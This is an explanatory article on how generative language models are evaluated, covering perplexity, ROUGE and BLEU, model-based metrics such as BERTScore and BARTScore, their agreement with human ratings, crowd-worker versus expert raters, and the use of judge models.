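# Evaluating generative language models: measures of text quality, choice of baselines, and fair benchmarks

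## What is compared when two text generators are compared?

A generative language model is a computer program that writes text, such as summaries, translations, stories or answers to questions. Researchers who introduce a new model usually argue that it writes better than earlier ones. To show this, they need a measure of text quality, rival systems, and equal conditions for all the systems compared. Each of these is harder to get right than it looks, partly because two systems can differ in many ways at once.

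### How the models write

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens roughly match words, but other languages can need more tokens per word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a twelve-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. Given some text as context, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In one of the textbook's examples, simplified to four candidates, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

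An autoregressive model turns such predictions into text one token at a time, from left to right. It picks a token, adds it to the context, computes new probabilities and repeats. This is the most common kind of language model today. GPT and Claude are autoregressive models with a single network, a decoder, that continues whatever text it receives. In an encoder-decoder model, one network (the encoder) converts the input into lists of numbers, and a second (the decoder) uses them to write the output. This arrangement suits translation and summarisation, where the output is a new text rather than a continuation of the input. BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is an encoder-decoder model whose decoder is autoregressive.

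To train the simplest kind of diffusion language model, developers replace a random share of the tokens in a human text with a blank symbol, the mask, and have the model restore them. To write, the model starts from a sequence of masks, predicts all the missing tokens, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats until no mask is left. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that these models are attractive because the number of passes depends on the chosen schedule, not on the length of the text, so they can reach thousands of tokens per second. Plain masked diffusion cannot revise a token once it has filled it in. Newer versions allow revision by masking some tokens again, or by starting from random tokens and keeping every position open to change.

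Companies have only recently begun to release diffusion language models, including Mercury 2 from Inception, Gemma Diffusion from Google and Nemotron Diffusion from NVIDIA. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, nobody has yet trained one with as much data and computing power as the leading autoregressive models. The two families also overlap. Gemma Diffusion generates blocks of 256 tokens from left to right, like an autoregressive model, and uses diffusion only inside each block.

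Models of every design are trained in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on material for a specific task, such as pairs of articles and summaries. Developers train chat models in further stages to follow instructions, give the answers people prefer and solve problems with checkable solutions.

A trained model only yields probabilities, so someone has to choose a procedure, called decoding, for turning them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive prose. Beam search keeps several promising partial texts as it goes and returns the most probable one; it works well for translation. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. In Jurafsky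 and Martin's "So long and thanks for" example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The same model can therefore produce dull or erratic text depending on the temperature, which is not part of its training.

### Perplexity

The oldest way to compare language models avoids looking at their writing altogether. Researchers take human text that they kept out of the training data (held-out text) and check how well each model predicts it. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the perplexity is

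$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token. Lower perplexity is better.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the third token had a probability of only 1/1000, the perplexity would rise to 20, so a few badly predicted tokens can have a large effect on the result.

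Using more context lowers perplexity. In the textbook's chapter on *n-gram language models*, simple models that count word sequences, a model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962 on *Wall Street Journal* text. A model that uses the previous word has a perplexity of 170, and one that uses the previous two words has a perplexity of 109.

Those three figures are comparable only because the models share a vocabulary. The three-token text above has a total probability of 1/64. If another model splits the same text into six smaller tokens and also gives the whole a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, so it looks twice as good even though it predicts the text equally well. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity only to compare models that split text in the same way. The model must also never have trained on the held-out text, or it will look better than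 it is.

An autoregressive model gives the probabilities in the formula directly. For a diffusion model, the exact probability of a text generally cannot be computed, so researchers compute a bound instead. They mask random shares of the text, measure how well the model restores it, and average over many shares. The result is an upper bound on the perplexity, so the true value may be lower. Autoregressive models still lead in this comparison, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the best perplexity of any kind of language model as their main advantage.

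Perplexity has a more basic limit as well. It measures prediction of other people's text, and decoding does not enter into it, so two systems with the same perplexity can write very different prose. Better perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks, but it does not guarantee them. (Generative perplexity, in which a second model scores text that the tested model has written, is a separate measure despite the name.)

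### Tasks, and two collections of news

How to judge the writing itself depends on the task. In summarisation, translation and paraphrase, an input limits what a good output can contain. A summary that reports a fire where the article reports a flood is wrong, however well it reads. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story from a one-line prompt, the prompt rules out very little. Researchers can compare a summary with the article or with a reference, a text that a human wrote for the same input. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, points out that text written without an input has neither a source nor a reference to compare it with.

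The input narrows the range of good outputs more in some tasks than in others. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) observe in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that even a single document allows many good summaries. Perplexity gives a rough idea of how much the input narrows the range. One small model that Lewis and colleagues trained had a perplexity of about 24 on long answers to open questions, but only about 6 or 7 on news summaries.

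Much of the research on summarisation uses two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The references in CNN/DailyMail are the bullet-point highlights that accompanied each article on the two news sites, which the dataset's makers merged into one text, as *XL-Sum* (2021) notes. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata introduced XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the introductory sentence from each and used it as the reference, which the system has to produce from the rest of the article.

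| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Single words in the reference that are absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Word pairs in the reference that are absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

The last two rows, from counts by Narayan and colleagues, matter most. A CNN/DailyMail reference stays fairly close to the article, so a system can do well by copying the right sentences. On XSum, a system does better by rewording. In one XSum article, about a plane that came down on a beach near Lisbon, "a young girl" and "a small recreational plane" become a child and a light aircraft in the reference.

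XSum's construction also has a drawback. The journalist wrote that first sentence to open the story, so it may contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, mentions a filtered version of the dataset from which researchers removed references that a classifier labeled unfaithful to the article. A system that performs well on one of these collections may not perform well on the other.

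### A better system or a better design?

A benchmark is a dataset with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so that researchers can test different systems in the same way. A baseline is a system they compare with a new one to interpret the new system's score. It may be a strong rival model or a script that summarizes an article by copying its first sentence. If a new system scores 42, it is well ahead of a script that scores 15 but barely ahead of one that scores 41.

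When a new system beats its baselines, its developers might conclude that it writes better text, and also that its design, say diffusion, caused the improvement. People often infer the second conclusion from the first, but it needs much more evidence, because a score depends on the combination of architecture, training data, computing power, tuning effort, decoding and prompt. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* warns that compute and tuning alone "can also massively confound results".

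Alder and Birch are two hypothetical summarisers with the same size, computing power and prompt. Alder is autoregressive. Its developers pretrained it on general web text and left its decoding settings at their defaults. Birch is a diffusion model. Its developers pretrained it on the same amount of text but included a large news archive, and they chose the best of forty decoding settings they tried. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, Alder scores 38 and Birch scores 42.

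A newspaper that wants summaries can stop there. If the scale tracks quality and the gap is more than luck, Birch is the better system, and the newspaper has no reason to care why. A researcher who is deciding whether to build the next model with diffusion is in a worse position, because the 4 points could come from the design, the news archive or the tuning. Finding out takes further runs, and these could turn out in very different ways:

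| Run | Possible outcome A | Possible outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, as published | 38 | 38 |
| Alder, with the news archive | 41 | 38.5 |
| Alder, with the news archive and forty decoding settings tried | 43 | 39 |
| Birch, as published | 42 | 42 |

In outcome A, diffusion makes the system a point worse, but the better data and tuning make up for the loss. In outcome B, diffusion adds 3 points. The published scores are the same in both, so the researcher cannot tell from them which is true. Three differences with two options each make eight possible systems, and the paper reports results for two. The effects also need not be additive, since a news archive might help a diffusion model more than an autoregressive one.

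Researchers usually address this problem with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system, leave the rest alone and measure again. Lewis and colleagues pretrained small models to repair text with some passages masked and the sentences shuffled. When they dropped the shuffling, perplexity rose from 5.41 to 5.83 on CNN/DailyMail but barely changed on XSum (6.62 with shuffling, 6.61 without). So the shuffling seems to have helped on only one of the two datasets.

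Comparing whole families of models is harder, because some differences are part of the design. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) keeps the architecture and data pipeline fixed and varies only the order in which the models learn to predict tokens. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained a small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, with the same number of training steps and the same hardware. Vicentino described the generation method as the only variable, but the diffusion model had 31.6% more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

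The two models also used different decoding settings. The autoregressive model sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least likely tokens, which favours the most common opening, while the diffusion model started at a temperature of 1.2. Of 1,000 stories from the autoregressive model, 99.8% began with the word "Once", whereas 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. Vicentino attributes this difference to the architecture, which may be right, but running both models at several temperatures would help to show how much of it comes from the settings.

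The effects of different training methods can be hard to separate in commercial-scale models. Google started with the weights of an autoregressive Gemma model and continued training to produce Gemma Diffusion, so its scores against autoregressive models partly reflect autoregressive pretraining.

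## How much does overlap with a human-written text tell us?

The most common way to score a summary is to count the words it shares with a reference. The usual score for this is ROUGE, which comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In the basic form, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the score is a recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the summary:

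$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference that the summary matches}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this series by the length of the reference. A long summary can match more of the reference just by being long, so most papers report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the summary that matches the reference. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, is based on precision. It combines the shares of word sequences in the output that match the reference, usually for sequences of one to four words, and lowers the result if the output is too short.

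Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new budget", and a system writes "the council rejected the new budget". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6. Three of the five word pairs match ("the council", "the new" and "new budget"), so ROUGE-2 is 3/5. ROUGE-L is also 5/6. A second system writes "councillors passed next year's spending plan". This is true, but it shares no word with the reference and scores zero on all three measures.

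Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, and good systems get a ROUGE-1 of roughly 40 to 50 on news. The false six-word sentence would get 83. Real summaries are longer, so the problem is less visible, but it remains. In a 50-word summary, swapping "approved" for "rejected" lowers ROUGE-1 by about 2 points.

### Scores that use a language model

BERTScore gives credit for matches in meaning. It relies on BERT, a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the words around the token. Tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. The calculation has four steps:

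1. BERT computes embeddings for all tokens of the summary and the reference.
2. A program compares every summary token with every reference token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. For each summary token, the program keeps the similarity to its best match in the reference. The average of these values is the precision. The same procedure from the reference's side gives the recall.
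4. The final score is the F1 of the two.

With summary embeddings ê₁ to êₘ and reference embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the two averages are

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(\hat e_i, e_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\cos(\hat e_i, e_j)$$

The sentence about the spending plan now gets some credit, because "spending" and "plan" resemble "budget". But "rejected" also resembles "approved", since the two verbs occur in the same kinds of sentences, so the false summary would very probably still score higher.

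BARTScore, which Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, introduced, involves no matching at all. BART reads one text and computes how probable the other text is as a continuation of its task, token by token. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\text{BARTScore}(x \to y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

If BART gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the score is −1.39. This is minus the logarithm of 4, the perplexity we got from the same probabilities in the earlier example. So BARTScore is essentially minus the logarithm of the perplexity of one text given another, which makes higher scores (closer to zero) better.

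BARTScore measures different things depending on which text is given and which is scored. Scoring the summary given the article tests faithfulness and needs no reference. Scoring the summary given the reference corresponds to precision, and scoring the reference given the summary corresponds to recall. Yuan and colleagues also tried a BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. In 16 of 22 test settings, some version of BARTScore agreed with human ratings better than the leading rival metrics.

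BERTScore and BARTScore both have blind spots. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts in a controlled way and checked whether the scores fell. BERTScore, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and most versions of BARTScore failed a test with the ends of the texts cut off. Every version of BARTScore failed a test with repeated text, and some versions of both BERTScore and BARTScore failed when the "summary" was a copy of the source.

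He and colleagues also checked whether a scoring model favours its relatives. They fine-tuned BART and T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, on CNN/DailyMail, and had each score the other's summaries as well as its own:

| Scoring model | Score for BART-base summaries | Score for T5-base summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.392 |
| T5-base | −0.335 | −0.226 |

Each model scores its own summaries highest. The researchers did not collect human ratings for this test, so it is unclear which summaries were better, but the two rankings can't both be right. The bias was weaker in a version that compares the summary with a reference. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) likewise reports that higher scores due to this bias do not necessarily mean better text. BARTScore is therefore a risky choice for comparing a new design with BART, because it may favour the baseline.

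### Do the scores agree with people?

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings and check whether the metric produces the same order. They often measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and 0.5 means agreement on three pairs out of four (ignoring ties).

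*Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) distinguishes two ways to measure a metric's agreement with human judgments. System-level agreement compares rankings of systems by their average scores over many articles. Summary-level agreement compares rankings of different systems' summaries of the same article. Averaging cancels many of a metric's errors, so a metric can rank systems fairly well and still be nearly useless for choosing between two particular summaries.

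The best-known study of this kind is by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 systems of 2017 to 2019, and three experts rated each summary on four qualities. The system-level taus were mostly modest:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
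| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

A summary's length was a better guide to its consistency than ROUGE-L or BERTScore, even though the test favoured those scores by using 11 references for each article, where most datasets have one. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 did best on consistency, which is surprising because they penalise replacing "approved" with "rejected" no more than replacing it with a synonym. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this happened because most systems of the time copied heavily from the article, and copied sentences are both accurate and rich in matching words.

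Sixteen systems are also too few for precise estimates. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) put the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation on this dataset at −0.09 to 0.84, which ranges from useless to very good.

Deutsch and colleagues objected mainly that a typical test of a metric includes pairs of very good and very bad systems, which are easy to tell apart, while a researcher with a new system usually compares it with one that is almost as good. In the papers they surveyed, the average improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, so they recalculated tau using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. On these pairs, ROUGE-1 identified the better system about as often as chance would, with tau falling from 0.45 to 0.08 on the SummEval data and from 0.73 to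 0 on a second dataset, REALSumm.

Deutsch and colleagues warn that few pairs of systems are this close, and that the human ratings may be too noisy to rank such similar systems, which could explain part of the disagreement. They do consider gaps of 5 to 10 points reliable, and they expect many small gains to add up to real progress over the years, even if any single gain may be illusory.

Agreement with human ratings is worse for single texts. *References Matter* (2025) finds weak or no correlation in the SummEval data between human ratings of individual summaries and their scores on ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and two other metrics. Correlations were generally higher for whole systems.

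### When people preferred the lower score

Nearly all the systems in these early studies had been trained on reference texts from the same dataset used to test them. Around 2022, overlap scores became unreliable as a measure of quality because large models that work from an instruction alone had not been trained on those references.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems. BRIO was a leading summariser with separate versions fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T0 had been trained on data for many tasks, including both of these datasets. The third system was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. As far as the researchers knew, it had not been trained on either dataset. It was given only the article and a request to summarise it, in three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles.

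GPT-3's training data might have included older articles, so the researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022. They recruited 60 people for each outlet. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. The researchers deliberately left "best" undefined and asked people to think of what they would like to see when browsing the web. They computed the ROUGE scores on different articles, 500 from each dataset's standard test set.

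| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |

For BBC-style summaries, raters ranked the systems in the reverse of their ROUGE order, and the system they liked most had half the ROUGE-L score of the one they liked least. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 below BRIO on both datasets. On the CNN data, GPT-3 scored lower than earlier papers had reported for a script that copies the first three sentences of the article.

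The likely explanation is that ROUGE measured how well a system had learned the references' style. Results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, support this. It was the only one of the four that T0 had not trained on, and the only one on which GPT-3 beat T0 (22.2 to 21.4 ROUGE-L).

The votes favored GPT-3 overall, but the three raters unanimously chose its summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its sentences were also longer, at 23 words on CNN against BRIO's 16, which may have swayed some raters. The BBC comparison also put BRIO at a disadvantage. XSum articles lack their first sentence, so the XSum version of BRIO was trained on incomplete articles, and it produced obvious junk on about 30% of the BBC articles. The researchers replaced these outputs by hand, but the replacements often contained factual errors. GPT-3 still won comfortably on CNN, where this problem did not arise.

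### What if the references are bad?

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the reference summaries alongside the systems' summaries. They tested ten large language models and two fine-tuned summarisers on 100 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three crowd workers rated each summary for faithfulness to the article (yes or no, shown below as an average between 0 and 1) and for coherence and relevance (1 to 5).

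| Summaries | Faithfulness, CNN/DM | Coherence, CNN/DM | Relevance, CNN/DM | Faithfulness, XSum | Coherence, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets' own references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The references came last in every column. In an earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues, experts rated the coherence of the CNN/DailyMail references at 3.26, compared with 4.16 for the first three sentences of the article. Some of those references contained links and teasers for other stories, and many were less coherent because they had been merged from bullet points. The XSum references do badly on faithfulness mainly because they are introductory sentences containing facts that the rest of the article lacks.

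Bad references also make systems worse. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into GPT-3's prompt as examples, the faithfulness of its summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77. A fine-tuned model learns from hundreds of thousands of such references, so BRIO's poor results may be due more to its training data than to fine-tuning.

ROUGE-L's usefulness varied. Across systems, its rank correlation (tau) with human ratings of relevance was 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail. Its correlation with faithfulness ratings on XSum was −0.27, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated less faithful.

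To find out whether better references would help, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 per article for summaries of about 50 words. Crowd workers rated these 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with 0.64 for the old references across the two datasets. When ROUGE-L was recalculated for XSum with the new references, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. So word counting only partly explains the failure on XSum, and much of it came from the poor quality of the old references.

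Even good references are less informative once a system writes as well as the people who supply them, because low overlap with a reference may then reflect only a difference in style. In blind comparisons, people liked the freelancers' summaries and GPT-3's about equally often.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Good summaries of the same article by different people overlap surprisingly little. *References Matter* scores human summaries against other people's summaries of the same document and finds an average ROUGE-L between 25 and 29 on three datasets, with 28.5 on CNN/DailyMail. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 24.7, not far below that figure, and BRIO scored 31.4, above it. The two studies used different articles and references, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BRIO matched the CNN highlights better than another person would have.

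The ranking of systems therefore depends on whose summary happens to be the reference. The researchers behind *References Matter* drew one human reference per document at random, ranked the systems and repeated this 100 times. With ROUGE or BLEU, the resulting rankings agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the three datasets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. On the SummEval articles, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. (This holds for the version that takes the best match among the references. Averaging over them works better.)

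Three raters also scored summaries that four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote for 48 documents in 12 genres. None of the metrics had more than a weak correlation with the ratings of individual summaries, and adding references did not help. This fits earlier work, which found that metrics get worse as the texts get better. But four models are too few to judge how well the metrics rank whole systems.

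*LLM-ReSum* (2026) tests 14 metrics on seven datasets. Word-overlap metrics did moderately well on news and failed on long documents. BERTScore had a tau of about 0.5 on SummEval and on scientific papers, but −0.46 on GovReport, a collection of long government reports. A metric that works on news can therefore tend to rank worse summaries higher on another type of text.

The studies disagree even on one dataset. *LLM-ReSum* reports a tau of 0.55 for ROUGE-L on SummEval, while Fabbri and colleagues found no more than 0.26 for any of their four qualities. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such tests, explains that results often disagree because researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human ratings of uneven quality. A claim that a metric "correlates with human judgment" means little without these details.

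### One name, several scores

Two papers that both report "ROUGE-L" may be reporting the results of different calculations. One version treats the summary and the reference each as a single string of words, and another compares them sentence by sentence. Suppose the reference is "The mayor resigned. The council approved the budget." and the summary has the same two sentences in the opposite order. If each text is treated as a single string, the longest common subsequence is "the council approved the budget", which is five of the reference's eight words, and ROUGE-L is 0.63. If they are compared sentence by sentence, every word matches and ROUGE-L is 1.

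Scores also depend on how a program prepares the words. Some programs reduce words to their stems before counting, so that "approves" matches "approved". For our reference about the council, the summary "the council approves new budgets" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 3/6 without stemming and 5/6 with it. The effect is smaller in practice. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, reports that its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about 3 points after a change of software package, chiefly because the new package applied stemming by default. That is still six times the average improvement that Deutsch and colleagues found in papers on CNN/DailyMail.

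Readers often can't check which version of a metric a paper used. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey, found that authors named the software library for only 34.2% of the metrics at one conference on text generation (INLG) and 42.6% at a larger one (ACL). *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a 2018 finding that BLEU scores from different papers are not comparable. BLEU at least has a convenient remedy in SacreBLEU, a package that prints a short code with all the settings. For any of these metrics, it is safest to score all systems' outputs with the same program.

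### Why keep overlap scores at all?

Researchers have known about most of these weaknesses for years and still use ROUGE. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% reported nothing else. *References Matter* finds ROUGE in 79% of recent summarisation papers and BERTScore, the second most common measure, in 44%.

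ROUGE takes very little compute, works in many languages with little adaptation, and gives the same result every time as long as the program and settings stay the same. A developer can run it on thousands of summaries after every change to a system. If the score drops from 35 to 12 overnight, the developer can tell that something has broken without asking human raters.

Overlap scores are also hard to inflate with some of the tricks that work on language models. He et al. replaced summaries with a sentence stating only that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. The overall score from UniEval, a metric that uses a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the text, rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while the score from ROUGE-L, an overlap measure, fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

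Large differences between systems of the same kind can be informative. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the large language models, a model that led another by more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually had better human ratings too. A gap of that size is weak evidence of better quality when only one of the models was trained on the references. On CNN, for example, BRIO was almost 7 points ahead of GPT-3, but readers preferred GPT-3.

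## Can human raters or judge models settle which text is better?

Readers liked GPT-3's summaries best although ROUGE ranked them last, which suggests asking people instead of relying on overlap scores. Researchers usually ask raters to score each text, typically from 1 to 5, on a quality such as grammar or coherence, and then average the scores. Averaging assumes that the difference between 1 and 2 equals the difference between 4 and 5, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) criticizes papers for rarely mentioning this assumption. It also cites a 2007 finding that people took longer and agreed less when they scored machine translations than when they ranked them.

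In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts for the same input and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but the result doesn't show how big the difference is, or whether both texts are bad. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 190 for twenty.

Neither method identifies the faulty passage. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, notes this gap for scales. Raters can fill it by marking each error in the text and naming its type. Scarecrow is one such scheme for crowd workers, and professional translators use another called MQM. Marking errors takes more work, and a story without errors can still be dull. Marking errors can also change which system wins. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes an earlier study in which professional translators applied MQM to translation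 systems that crowd workers had already scored. The two rankings differed substantially, but the raters had changed as well as the method.

### Crowd workers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020, all of which used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to collect ratings of stories, puns, paraphrases and similar texts. Of these papers, 24 used a five-point scale and 23 used rankings. Many left out details needed to trust or repeat the study: 14 did not give the number of raters, 32 gave no worker qualifications, and 35 did not mention pay.

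The researchers then tried out the most common design. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit with a human-written story for each, cut to at most 150 words. For the same prompts they generated stories with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that they had fine-tuned on the Reddit collection. GPT-2's stories were grammatical but often drifted away from the prompt, so a sound method should have rated them clearly lower. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5:

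| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowd workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
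| Crowd workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as highly as other workers rated human-written stories. A researcher who collected the ratings of the human stories on the first day would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were slightly more likable. Workers rated the human stories higher only when they saw both kinds together, probably because people who read only weak stories lower their standards.

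Three English teachers saw the difference between the human and GPT-2 stories without comparing them side by side. They rated the GPT-2 stories a week after the human ones and did not know that a machine had written them. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Some crowd workers seem to have barely read the stories. When the researchers dropped everyone with a median time below 40 seconds per story, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. The teachers took about 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. Their ratings cost $187.50 per 200 stories, compared with $144 for crowd workers. Three teachers are a small sample, but three others hired online gave comparable results.

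### Taste, mistakes and facts

Even the teachers often disagreed. Their agreement on GPT-2's stories, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.54 for relevance to the prompt but −0.07 for likability. Two of them later met to discuss the stories they had disagreed on most. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own rating. Other disagreements came from missing background knowledge, or from slang that suited the story but was ungrammatical. They resolved 80% of the cases by talking, and the rest remained because one was stricter than the other. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained raters guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text, and some cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers.

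People agree much more about whether a summary's facts are right than about whether they like it. Narayanan reanalysed the SummEval ratings and found that two experts' scores correlated at 0.90 for consistency with the article, but only at 0.45 for relevance. (The experts had seen one another's scores before their second round, which probably raised both figures.) But raters only catch factual errors if they read the article, since a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, BRIO's XSum summaries beat GPT-3's on coherence but were far less faithful to the article. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that crowd workers tend to judge a text's form rather than its content. If raters are asked only which text is better, each decides how much accuracy counts.

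SummEval also includes ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by five crowd workers each, and Narayanan finds almost no correlation between these and the experts' ratings (0.01 to 0.07). Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. But their scores depended on the article, and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. Collecting more ratings of this kind would produce a very stable average that contains almost no information about the systems.

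### How a judge model works

Careful readers are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use a judge model instead, which is a language model that rates or compares texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular. For a pairwise judgement, the prompt contains the user's question, answers A and B, and a request to name the better one or declare a tie. Researchers often add a list of qualities to consider, and ask the judge to give reasons and to state its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

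A judge model can also score a single text. Narayanan asked the model for a digit from 1 to 5 and averaged all five digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of using only the digit it would have printed. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's verdicts matched each other.

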